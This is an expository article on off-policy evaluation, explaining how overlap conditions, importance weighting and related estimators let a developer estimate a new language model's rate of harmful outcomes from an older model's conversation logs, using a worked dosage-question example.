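# Estimating a New Model's Behaviour from an Older Model's Logs: Overlap Conditions and the Groups They Leave Out

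## What the logs record and what overlap requires

Off-policy evaluation uses records produced under one decision rule to estimate how a different rule would perform. It matters most in fields such as medicine, advertising and recommendation, where trying a new rule on real people can be expensive or unethical. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service that picks one item for each user's home page. The service has records of what its current system recommended and who pressed play, and it wants to know how a new system would have performed with the same users.

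Before replacing a language model already in service, its developer wants to know how often the new model will do something harmful once the public is using it. The developer has logs of users' conversations with the old model, but these are direct evidence only about the old model. They are also evidence about the new model to the extent that both models would meet the same situations and could respond in the same ways. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity.

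Real logs are incomplete even before the overlap condition is applied. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The data came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, and the coding tool Codex. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, because their processing pipeline could not handle them. They note that their estimates best represent the conversations that remained.

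### Three quantities and one target

Predicting how a new model will behave can mean predicting what it writes in a given situation, such as whether it answers or refuses when asked for the dose of a sedative. It can also mean predicting what happens to the user afterwards, such as whether the person takes too much. A developer deciding on a release mostly wants to know the share of all conversations in a deployment in which some behaviour or harm occurs. That share depends on the mix of questions users bring as well as on the replies and their consequences.

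These are easy to confuse. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the same work, presents the method as a forecast of how often undesired behaviours will appear after release. The forecast is based on rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which Williams and colleagues obtained by having a model grade the last reply in each conversation. The rates therefore measure what the model wrote across a deployment, not what happened to the users.

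The *context* $x$ is everything the model sees before it responds, including earlier turns and tool results. For a chat model, this is the conversation up to and including the latest user message, often called the prefix. The *response* $a$ is what the model then produces, which may be a tool call. The *outcome* $y$ is a number attached to the result, here 1 if something bad happened and 0 if not. Each model assigns a probability to every response in every context, written $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)$. In the off-policy literature, the old model is the logging policy and the new model is the target policy.

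Two quantities attach to each logged record. Its *propensity* is $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)$, the probability with which the old model chose the response it gave. Its *importance weight* is the new model's probability of that response divided by the old model's:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}$$

The developer's target is then

$$V(\text{new}) = E_{x}\; E_{a \sim \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mu(x,a)\big]$$

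where $\mu(x,a)$ is the mean outcome when response $a$ follows context $x$. Reading from the inside out: take the mean outcome of each response, average over the responses the new model would give in that context, then average over contexts. Because the outcome here is 0 or 1, $V$ is a rate of bad outcomes, and lower is better.

The outer average is taken over the contexts that arrived while the logs accumulated. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, stress that $V$ is counterfactual, describing what would have happened if the new rule had been running during that period. $V$ can also serve as a forecast only if contexts keep arriving in the same proportions.

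### A worked example

Suppose the developer has 100,000 logged conversations, each with a single response. General questions make up 92% of them. The old model answers these directly 80% of the time and calls a tool 20% of the time, while the new model would do each half the time. Direct answers lead to a bad outcome in 0.1% of cases and tool calls in 0.4%. The other 8% of conversations are questions about drug dosage. The old model always refuses these, the new model would refuse half of them, and a refusal never leads to a bad outcome.

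| Question | Response | Old model | New model | Logged conversations | Bad outcomes in the logs | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Direct answer | 80% | 50% | 73,600 | about 74 | 0.625 |
| General | Tool call | 20% | 50% | 18,400 | about 74 | 2.5 |
| Dosage | Refusal | 100% | 50% | 8,000 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dosage | Answer | 0% | 50% | 0 | nothing to count | undefined |

The bottom row is the empty cell. Write $q$ for the rate of bad outcomes when a model answers a dosage question. The target works out as

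$$V(\text{new}) = 0.92\,(0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.5 \times 0.004) + 0.08\,(0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times q) = 0.0023 + 0.04\,q$$

The logs supply everything in this expression except $q$. The factor 0.04 is the *unsupported share*, the fraction of the new model's behaviour that falls on pairs of context and response the old model could never produce. Although this share is small, it could easily include the harm that worries the developer most, since the old model presumably refused dosage questions because answering them can be dangerous.

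An estimate that reweights the logs and ignores the gap leaves out the term $0.04\,q$. In the general formula given by Douglas and colleagues, the bias is the new policy's probability of each unsupported action times that action's mean reward, summed over actions and averaged over contexts. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) characterises the bias in the same way. More data reduces random error but not this bias, because even a million logs from this old model would contain 80,000 refusals of dosage questions and no answers.

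### When the logs identify the target

Each logged conversation contains one response and the outcome that followed it. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, described estimating causal effects as in a sense a missing-data problem, because a patient receives one treatment and nobody observes the same patient's outcome under the other. Let $Y(a)$ be the outcome that would follow if the model gave response $a$. The developer wants the average of $Y(a)$ over all conversations with context $x$, but the logs contain $Y(a)$ only for those in which the old model gave $a$.

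Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, set out line by line the assumptions that close this gap. For a single context their argument comes down to two equalities:

$$E[Y(a) \mid x] \;=\; E[Y(a) \mid A = a,\, x] \;=\; E[Y \mid A = a,\, x]$$

The left equality restricts the conversations with context $x$ to those in which the old model gave response $a$. This is valid if nothing outside the recorded context influenced both the response and the outcome, a condition called unconfoundedness, exchangeability or "no unrecorded common causes". The right equality replaces a hypothetical outcome with a recorded one. It requires *consistency*, which means that a given response in a given context has the same consequences regardless of which model wrote it or what other users' conversations contained. Douglas and colleagues expect consistency to fail on social platforms, where one person's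 recommendation affects another person's behaviour. It could also fail for a chat model if users post its answers on a forum where others act on them.

Unconfoundedness is easier to satisfy with model logs than with medical records. A doctor may choose a drug because of something she noticed but never wrote down. A language model draws its reply at random from probabilities that depend only on its input, so the condition holds by construction if the log keeps the whole input, just as it does for a recommender that randomises with known probabilities. The condition can fail if the log omits part of the input. Suppose the old model read a user's uploaded blood test, but the log kept only the typed question. The test result then affected both the advice and the user's later health, and the logged text alone isn't enough to separate the effect of the advice from that of the test result. Dropping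 every conversation with an attachment, as Williams and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the estimate then no longer covers people who upload files.

Overlap is needed because the middle and right-hand terms must be defined. $E[Y \mid A = a, x]$ is an average over conversations in which response $a$ occurred. There are no such conversations for answers to dosage questions, so the average is undefined and the first equality fails, no matter how complete the log is or how stable the consequences are.

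Rosenbaum and Rubin stated the overlap requirement when they introduced the propensity score. For two treatments, they defined the score as $e(x)$, the probability that a person with recorded characteristics $x$ receives treatment 1. They proved that among people with the same score, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of recorded characteristics, so an analyst can compare people with equal scores without matching them on every characteristic. For the comparison to give an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect, they assumed strongly ignorable assignment, which combines unconfoundedness with the overlap requirement, $0 < e(x) < 1$.

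They also listed three things that a randomised trial guarantees and other data do not: the investigator knows the propensity score, the recorded characteristics include everything that decided who got which treatment, and every person had some chance of getting either treatment. A developer's logs can share the first two guarantees, since the developer owns the rule that chose the responses. The logs may lack the third, because nothing in the training of a language model ensures that it gives every response some chance, and safety training often aims to give some responses no chance.

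### One-sided overlap

Rosenbaum and Rubin's inequality has two sides because they were comparing two treatments. To estimate the difference between answering every dosage question and refusing every one, an analyst needs logged examples of both. Evaluating a single policy requires less overlap. In *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2020) require adequate propensities only for the treatments that the policy would give. Douglas and colleagues call this weak overlap, which means that $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x) > 0$ wherever $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) > 0$. Responses that only the old model gives are harmless because they receive a weight of zero.

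The overlap condition is therefore asymmetric in a way that matters for safety. Old logs can support an estimate for a model that has become more cautious on some topic, but not for one that has begun to answer questions its predecessor never answered. In the reverse of the earlier example, the old model answered half of the dosage questions and the new one refuses them all. Overlap then holds, because the logs contain thousands of refusals that can be used in the estimate for the new model.

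This one-sided condition is enough to compare the new model with the old one, because the old model's rate of bad outcomes can be calculated directly by averaging over the logs. That rate is about 147 per 100,000 conversations.

### How much overlap is enough

A positive probability makes the target a definite function of the data, but the target can still be hard to estimate. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, distinguish population overlap, $0 < e(x) < 1$, from *strict overlap*, under which the score stays between some fixed $\eta$ and $1 - \eta$. They do so because the propensity is in the denominator of the formula for the best achievable variance. If propensities can come arbitrarily close to zero, the variance is unbounded, and no method that avoids assumptions about the outcomes is guaranteed the usual rate of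 improvement, in which four times the data halves the error. Only the lower bound, $\eta$, matters for evaluating one policy.

Suppose the old model had answered dosage questions with probability 1 in 10,000. The new model answers half of them, so each logged answer would carry a weight of 5,000. The estimate for the whole group would then depend on one or two users, if the logs contained any such answers.

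*Effective sample size* measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of records when all weights are equal and falls as a few records come to dominate. For the general questions in the example, with weights of 0.625 and 2.5, the 92,000 conversations are equivalent to 58,880 equally weighted ones, which is a mild loss. Adding the 8,000 refused dosage questions, each with weight 0.5, raises the effective sample size to about 63,200, even though that group contains an empty cell. The formula includes only recorded conversations, so a high effective sample size is not evidence of overlap.

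An average can also hide a failure of overlap. The old model calls a tool on 20% of general questions. It might have a 20% chance of calling the tool on any question, in which case the logs hold both responses for every sort of question. The worked example assumes this. But the model might instead always call the tool for a certain fifth of questions, perhaps those about current events, and never for the rest. The logs would then hold only one response for each sort of question, and there would be no overlap anywhere. D'Amour and colleagues show that the more an analyst records about each case, the closer the record comes to predicting the treatment, so the detail that makes unconfoundedness believable also makes overlap harder to satisfy. They also show that under strict overlap with floor $\eta$, no classifier that sees only the context can guess the treatment with accuracy above $1 - \eta$,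 which gives a way to check for overlap. If a classifier could tell from the question alone whether the old model called the tool, and was right 99% of the time, the floor would be at most 1%.

### Empty by rule or empty by chance

A cell can be empty because the old model could not give the response, usually called a structural violation, or because it could but the sample was too small to include it, called a practical violation. Zivich and colleagues call these deterministic and stochastic violations. In their account, a structural violation means the data do not determine the answer, while a practical one means the data determine it in principle but it cannot be estimated from this sample.

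They illustrate this with a sample of patients in four groups, in one of which all 15 patients took the treatment. The sample might have come from a population where patients in that group can never go untreated, or from one where each has a 1% chance of going untreated. In the second population, a group of 15 would include no untreated patients about 86% of the time. The same table of data could come from either population, so only knowledge from outside the data can settle which one it was.

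The dosage questions raise the same doubt on a larger scale. After 8,000 refusals in a row, a true answer rate much above 1 in 2,700 is hard to believe. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is still quite possible, since it would produce no answers in a log of this size 45% of the time. A log a thousand times as long would contain around 800 answers at that rate, but none if a filter blocks every dosage question before the model sees it. The example assumes an absolute rule, but a developer reading real logs would have to find out whether there is one. Unlike an epidemiologist, the developer can check whether a filter exists or put the same question to the old model many thousands of times.

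Trained refusals probably fall between structural and practical violations. Zivich and colleagues discuss giving penicillin to patients with a known allergy. The probability is above zero because hospitals make mistakes, but the researchers are willing to call the violation structural, and their formal definition counts any probability below a chosen floor as a violation. A model might also, very rarely, answer a request it was trained to refuse. It is safer to treat its refusals as structural, because a remedy for a structural violation also works on a practical one, whereas collecting more data or smoothing over the gap with a statistical model works only on a practical one.

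Some gaps are structural. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* deals with a logging policy that gives some actions zero probability. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) covers the extreme case of a policy with no randomness, and reports that existing estimators "fail drastically" there. The old model is deterministic in this way on dosage questions. There is a similar gap when the new model has a tool that the old one lacked. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) concludes that existing methods cannot evaluate new actions at all, because the historical data contain no rewards for them.

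Logs can also be missing contexts. Oberst and colleagues point out that a propensity model may return an adequate value for a kind of person who never appeared in the study, so they require a case to lie within the studied population as well as to have adequate propensities. Both models might respond in much the same way to an Enterprise customer's question, but the ChatGPT logs would still contain no record of how often such questions arise.

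### What a developer can fill in

Most of the statistics above comes from fields where researchers cannot obtain the missing observations. A hospital, for example, cannot learn how last year's patients would have responded to a drug they never took. A model developer can usually fill the gap by running the new model on the logged questions, a procedure known as replay. Replaying the 8,000 dosage questions would give it around 4,000 answers where the logs had none.

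That supplies the responses, but whether it also supplies $q$ depends on what counts as a bad outcome. If the harm is visible in the text, such as an answer that says a lethal dose is safe, a competent grader can read the answers and count the harmful ones. If the harm is what a user does next, $q$ is still unknown, because no user has read those answers or acted on them.

In other conversations, even the new model's response is unavailable. The model may try to search a website that has since changed, or edit files that no longer exist in the state the user left them. Williams and colleagues name the realism of such tool use as a central challenge. OpenAI therefore divides its forecasting error into a part due to imperfect simulation of the production environment and a part due to changes in the prompts users send. It has no separate part for outcomes, because the same graders labelled the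 simulated and real replies. For the Enterprise customer, no prompt is stored, so the new model cannot be run on it.

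## Reweighting the old model's logged responses

Unlike replay, reweighting keeps the old model's responses and what their readers did next, but changes how much each record counts. If the new model would call a tool 2.5 times as often as the old one did, each logged tool call counts 2.5 times in the average.

Reweighting has the advantage of using real outcomes. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to the spelling corrector of a commercial search engine. For a week in late 2013, the engine randomised its corrections for a small fraction of users and logged the probability of each choice, which produced about 15 million records. A hired judge can't tell from the query whether someone who typed "CCN" meant CNN, but what the user then clicks on is better evidence. The researchers could use one such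 log to score any number of candidate correctors, whereas live experiments would have had to expose users to each one.

### Why the weighted average is unbiased

The simplest estimator, called inverse propensity scoring or plain weighting, multiplies each logged outcome by its importance weight and averages over all $n$ records:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i$$

It needs no simulator and no theory of how users behave. For a single context, the proof that it is right on average takes two lines:

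$$E[wY \mid x] = \sum_{a:\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x) > 0} \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}\,\mu(x,a)$$

$$\phantom{E[wY \mid x]} = \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)\,\mu(x,a)$$

The old model's probability cancels if the logged propensity is the true one. Overlap allows the second line to sum over every response the new model could give, even though the first line includes only responses the old model could give. Averaging over contexts then gives $V(\text{new})$.

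Being right on average is little comfort if single estimates scatter widely. Agarwal and Kakade give the variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(E\big[\sigma^2(x,a)\,w^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[\mu(x,a)\,w\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2(x,a)$ is the variance of the outcome for a given response in a given context. Both terms grow with the square of the weights, so the method works best when the two models mostly behave alike. They also report a result that, in the worst case over how outcomes might depend on responses, no estimator improves on plain weighting by more than a constant factor. Doing better requires knowing something about the outcomes.

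In the running example, the general questions have weights of 0.625 for direct answers and 2.5 for tool calls, and their effective sample size is 64% of the number of records. The 74 or so bad outcomes among direct answers count as 46 after weighting, and the 74 or so among tool calls count as 184. The total is 230 per 100,000 conversations, or 0.23%. The usual 95% interval, based on the spread of the weighted outcomes, runs from 0.19% to 0.27%.

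The interval covers only sampling error. Plain weighting implicitly counts the new dosage answers, the unsupported 4%, as harmless. If 2% of them ended badly, the true rate would be 0.31%, which is outside the interval.

### What each estimator puts in the empty cell

When overlap is thin, plain weighting can also produce an estimate above the highest possible true rate. Suppose again that the old model answers one dosage question in 10,000, so that each logged answer has a weight of 5,000. If the log contains one such answer and it did harm, the estimate rises from 0.23% to 5.23%. The true rate can't be higher than 4.23%, even if every dosage answer the new model gives does harm.

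Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, recommend dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The result is a weighted average of recorded outcomes, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. It is slightly biased in small samples, but under overlap it converges to the true value. It also removes the noise from chance variation in the total weight. It helps much less when a single record has an enormous weight. In the thin-overlap case, the same unlucky record still produces an estimate of 5.18%.

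When a cell is empty, self-normalising changes what the estimate assumes about the missing responses. The weights in the original example average 0.96, and dividing 0.23% by 0.96 gives about 0.24%. This would be the rate if the new dosage answers caused harm as often as the new model's other responses. That is not a safe assumption for questions the old model always refused.

A newer alternative subtracts a fixed baseline $\beta$ from each outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

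$$\hat V_{\beta} = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \beta)$$

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that with the best choice of $\beta$, this estimator's error in large samples is never larger than that of self-normalising and is usually smaller. They still regard self-normalising as a stable default for very small samples. The proof assumes that the weights are bounded and have an expected value of 1, but the expected value is below 1 when there is an unsupported share. In the example, the estimator returns $0.0023 + 0.04\beta$ on average, so the baseline $\beta$ becomes the assumed harm rate for dosage answers. The variance-minimising baseline is 0.5%, which comes entirely from the spread of outcomes on other questions.

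*Clipping* replaces any weight above a cap $M$ with $M$. A lower cap reduces the variance and increases the bias. Li and colleagues describe a similar method, which raises very small propensities to a minimum value before dividing by them. With a cap of 50, the one bad dosage answer moves the thin-overlap estimate only to 0.28%. But the cap removes 99% of the weight that dosage answers should have had, so on average the estimate is almost the same as if they were harmless. In the original example, a cap of 50 changes nothing, because no recorded weight exceeds 2.5 and the missing answers have no weight to clip.

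The *doubly robust* estimator adds a statistical model $m(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome of any response in any context. It starts from the predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x_i)\,m(x_i,a) + w_i\,\big(y_i - m(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Agarwal and Kakade prove that, under overlap and with correct propensities, this estimator is unbiased no matter how bad the predictions are. Good predictions lower the variance because the weights then multiply only small errors. To avoid fitting and correcting the prediction model on the same records, they suggest fitting it on one half of the log and evaluating on the other, then swapping the halves. A variant called SWITCH uses only the prediction where a weight exceeds a threshold.

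The correction relies on logged records, and there are none of dosage answers, so the model's prediction for that cell enters the estimate uncorrected. A model that predicts from the type of response alone would give dosage answers the 0.1% rate of other direct answers, while one that predicts from the topic alone would give them a rate of zero, because every logged dosage conversation ended well.

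| Estimator | Estimated rate of bad outcomes | Harm rate assumed for the new dosage answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.230% | 0% |
| Doubly robust, predicting from response type | 0.234% | 0.1% |
| Self-normalised | 0.240% | 0.24% |
| Best additive baseline | 0.250% | 0.5% |

The four estimates are close together, but their agreement does not confirm that they are accurate. If 5% of dosage answers ended badly, the true rate would be 0.43% and all four estimates would be far too low. Agarwal and Kakade note that if two policies systematically disagree on some fraction of contexts, a bias proportional to that fraction is in general unavoidable.

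### The mean-weight check

The weights do at least give some warning. Under overlap, importance weights have an expected value of exactly 1, because they only move probability from some responses to others. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims prove a more general statement: the expected mean weight plus the unsupported share equals 1. In the example the mean is

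$$0.736 \times 0.625 + 0.184 \times 2.5 + 0.08 \times 0.5 = 0.96$$

which is short of 1 by exactly the 4% that the logs can't cover. A developer can calculate this without knowing which responses are missing, using only the logged propensities and the new model's probabilities for the same responses.

The check is precise when there are only a few actions and each is reasonably common. In logs of 100,000 conversations, the mean weight varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.002, so a mean of 0.96 is about 17 standard deviations below 1. The precision depends heavily on the rarest action. Under Sachdeva and colleagues' guarantee, if the smallest propensity is divided by 100, the developer needs 10,000 times as many records.

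The check can mislead when overlap is thin. If the old model answers one dosage question in 10,000, overlap holds and the expected mean weight is 1. But 45% of logs this size would contain no dosage answers and have a mean weight of 0.96, the same as if a rule had blocked those answers. Another 36% would contain exactly one dosage answer and have a mean weight of 1.01, which looks healthy even though the whole estimate for dosage answers would depend on one user.

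Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the problem is general. Let $L$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log weight over the responses the new model would give. When the log weights cluster around $L$, the sample needs roughly $e^L$ records, or about 485 million for $L = 20$. With far fewer, the mean weight will very probably fall well short of 1, even when overlap holds everywhere. Weights on whole text responses have this problem because long responses make the ratios highly unstable (*OTROPE*, 2026).

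Even with few actions, a faulty log can have a mean of 1. London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, turned the check into a formal test and noted that a faulty log can still pass. They recommend running it with artificial target policies, such as one that picks every action equally often or one that always picks the same action. In simulated logs with ten actions and 100,000 records, the test almost always caught the fault when the rarest action was unavailable in at least a tenth of the records, but began to miss it when that share was smaller.

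They were also concerned with filters that act after the logged choice, which are common in deployed systems. Suppose a filter blocks the tool on 10% of general questions and substitutes a direct answer, while the log still records a 20% chance of a tool call. Testing the policy "always call the tool" on those questions would give a mean weight of 0.9 instead of 1, exposing the error. Li and colleagues found that verifying the logged probabilities was one of the most critical steps in their work. One of their tests compares how often each action occurs with the frequency implied by the logged probabilities.

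All of these checks can miss an unrecorded common cause. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, consider a recommender whose propensities an analyst has to estimate from the log, without seeing the user information that the recommender relied on. They prove that the expected mean weight is still 1. In their simulation, one item pleases every user 70% of the time, while a niche item always pleases one kind of user and never pleases the other. The recommender mostly shows the niche item to the people who like it. If there are equally many users of each kind and the recommender chooses wrongly 10% of the time, reweighting gives the niche item a success rate of 90%, but showing it to everyone would please only half of them. An analyst who trusted the estimate would choose the niche item over the better one, even though the expected mean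 weight is 1.

### Learning from logs with missing support

Sachdeva and colleagues tested what happens when many actions lack support, using CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and a set of credit-card transactions. For the photographs, a classifier served as the logging policy by choosing a category for each image, and the log recorded only whether that choice was right. They set every propensity below 1% to zero and made the classifier's choices less and less random, until about 80% of the possible actions had no support. They then trained new policies on the logs and scored them on held-out data for which they knew all the answers.

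Policies trained with plain weighting got worse as support shrank. On the credit-card data, they did much worse still when the researchers subtracted 1 from every reward, so that rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. The subtraction didn't change the task, but plain weighting gives unsupported actions a reward of zero, which was now the best possible reward instead of the worst.

Plain weighting can understate harm when a developer scores bad outcomes as 1, because the missing dosage answers then receive a zero, the best possible score. The estimated rate of bad outcomes is 0.23%. If the developer scored good outcomes as 1 instead, the same logs would give 95.77% good outcomes, which implies that 4.23% were bad. The first figure assumes that none of the new dosage answers does harm, and the second that all of them do.

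Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies:

- **Restrict the actions.** The new policy may never do anything the old one could not. This removes the bias but performed poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. It also means consulting the old policy every time the new one acts.
- **Extrapolate the rewards.** The analyst fills the gaps with the worst possible reward or with a model's predictions. Doubly robust estimation does the latter automatically, and it performed well on both datasets. When the researchers weakened the prediction model by hiding some of its input features, performance dropped substantially.
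- **Restrict the policies.** Training considers only policies whose unsupported share is below a chosen limit, using the mean weight to estimate that share. This did well on both datasets and doesn't depend on a prediction model, so the researchers recommend it.

These remedies suit someone who is still choosing a policy, but a developer with a finished model has fewer options. Restricting the actions would mean releasing the new model with a rule to refuse all dosage questions, which would make 0.23% a fair estimate but deny users the answers. Limiting the unsupported share is less useful when the harm is rare, because even a 1% limit allows an error of up to one percentage point, over four times the estimate.

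### Old systems that never randomise

Some systems always take the same action in the same context. The weight is then undefined for every action except that one, so reweighting needs another source of variation. Two recent methods use such a source, but each requires an extra assumption.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* uses the randomness in users' clicks. A shop may always list three products in the same order, but customers still vary in which ones they click. The method computes weights from the probability that the user clicks on a given item instead of the probability that the system chose a ranking. In the paper's toy example, the three items have click probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 under the old ranking and 0.55, 0.39 and 0.48 under the new one, so the weights are about 0.69, 0.78 and 2.4. Ordinary weights would be undefined for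 every ranking except the one the shop used.

This works if every item users might click under the new ranking had some chance of being clicked under the old one, and if what happens after a click depends only on that item and the user. For instance, a customer's decision to buy a kettle must not depend on which other kettles were on the page. The analyst usually has to estimate the click probabilities, and errors in their ratios bias the result. The approach could suit an assistant that shows several links or suggested replies. It can't help with refused dosage questions, because users can't click on an answer that never appeared.

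Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-Generating Policies*, instead use cases near the threshold where a fixed rule switches from one action to another. For example, a filter might give each question a risk score, and the old system might refuse everything above 0.5. Questions scoring 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike, but the system answered one and refused the other, so comparing their outcomes shows the effect of answering. The method averages the old system's choices over a small neighbourhood of each context and treats the average as a propensity.

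To extend that comparison to all contexts, Narita and colleagues assume that the average difference in outcome between two actions is the same in every context. Without that assumption, the estimate applies only to cases on the boundary. For the filter, the assumption would mean that answering a question with a risk score of 0.95 adds no more harm than answering one that scores 0.5, which is implausible. The method is more credible for a small change to the threshold. Narita and colleagues used it on data from Mercari, an online marketplace that sent coupons according to a fixed rule, and predicted that sending coupons to more customers would bring in more revenue than it cost.

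Another option is to use data from similar actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deficient Support Using Side Information* (2022) uses known features of the actions to estimate the unsupported ones, and proves its estimators unbiased under assumptions that replace full support.

### Tools, styles and routes

Language models make some choices that are much smaller than a whole reply, such as whether to call a tool, whether to answer briefly or at length, or which of several models should handle a request. A log can record these choices with their probabilities, and each choice has few enough options for the weights to stay moderate.

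The running example has so far treated a tool call as the same action whichever model makes it. That is doubtful for a new model, which may write better search queries than the old one or misread the results more often, and whose direct answers will also differ. The rates of 0.1% and 0.4% were measured on the old model's answers and tool calls, but reweighting would apply them unchanged to the new model's. This is a failure of consistency, and adjusting the weights cannot fix it. Reweighting is much more defensible when the text generator stays the same and only the rule for choosing between a direct answer and a tool call changes.

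Routing fits that description, since a new router sends requests to the same models as the old one. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains a router using only the score of the model chosen for each prompt. Its data come from benchmarks that had already scored every candidate model, with the other scores hidden, so the feedback is simulated and is weak evidence about real users. For live traffic, *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) raises the question of whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to adjust for how the old router chose models.

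Logged outcomes may well be misleading if users pick the model themselves, even for choices that appear in the log many times. Someone who selects the most expensive model may have a harder problem and higher standards, and *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) points out that such differences affect both which model users choose and how they judge its output. With agents, a router may also switch models halfway through a task. The later steps then no longer start from the logged situation, and according to *The Replay Gap* (2026), naive replay of the old log ignores that shift entirely.

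In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) tried reweighting on a deployed health coach built on the language model Qwen3-235B. Seven students uploaded their Apple Health data and talked with the coach over several days, producing 350 turns and rating 280 of them from one to five stars. At each turn the coach chose web search, code, email or no tool, and either a concise or a detailed reply, which makes eight combinations. The researchers kept the text generator fixed and estimated how other rules for making these choices would have scored.

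They evaluated each turn separately, taking the conversation up to that point as given, and do not claim to have estimated a rule's value over a whole conversation. A coach that always used a tool would soon be having different conversations, and single-turn weights don't correct for that.

Ozolcer and Bae clipped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, or about one turn in 350. This low rate doesn't rule out a single turn having a large influence on the estimate, because a weight of 49 would not be clipped and could still make up about a seventh of the total weight in a log this small.

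A bigger concern is that the weights depend on the probabilities of the coach's choices, which the coach had not logged. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate them from features of the turn and the user. The calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools. An error of 16 percentage points matters a great deal when the true probability is small. If the coach had a 20% chance of using some tool and the classifier put it at 4%, the weight would be five times too large.

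The classifiers also worked from a summary of what the coach saw. If the coach tended to use tools on difficult questions, and users rated answers to those questions lower, part of the effect of difficulty would look like an effect of the tools. The mean weight could still be close to 1, as in Jeunen and London's simulation. A developer who still has the old model can avoid the reconstruction by running the model many times on the same context and counting how often it calls each tool.

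Always using a tool had the highest estimated total score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap. The ranking also depends on how Ozolcer and Bae combined the parts of the score, because never using a tool scored better on both the objective measure and user satisfaction when they estimated these separately.

The estimates also varied widely between kinds of user. Constant tool use appeared to help people with high health literacy and low confidence in their own abilities, and to harm those with low literacy and high confidence, whose estimated satisfaction fell by 1.4 standard deviations. With only seven people across four such groups, each group has fewer than two people on average, so a difference between groups may only reflect a difference between two students.

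## Why long text responses leave almost no overlap

Ozolcer and Bae's health coach chose among eight combinations of tool and style, and they did not change the wording of its replies. When a developer replaces one language model with another, the wording changes too, so the action is the whole reply. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2000}$ possible replies of 400 tokens.

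Almost no long reply will ever occur twice in a log. That alone doesn't rule out reweighting, which needs only the ratio of each logged reply's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. If the old model can pick any token at each step, every reply has some positive probability, so overlap holds in the literal sense. But the ratios spread out very quickly as replies get longer.

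### Small differences add up

Written out, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or average log weight over the new model's responses, is

$$L = E_{x}\,E_{a \sim \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the models are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A model's probability for a reply is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. The log weight of a reply is therefore a sum over its $T$ tokens, and so is the divergence:

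$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_{\text{new}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x, a_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x, a_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. No term can be negative, so a later token never cancels a difference that arose earlier.

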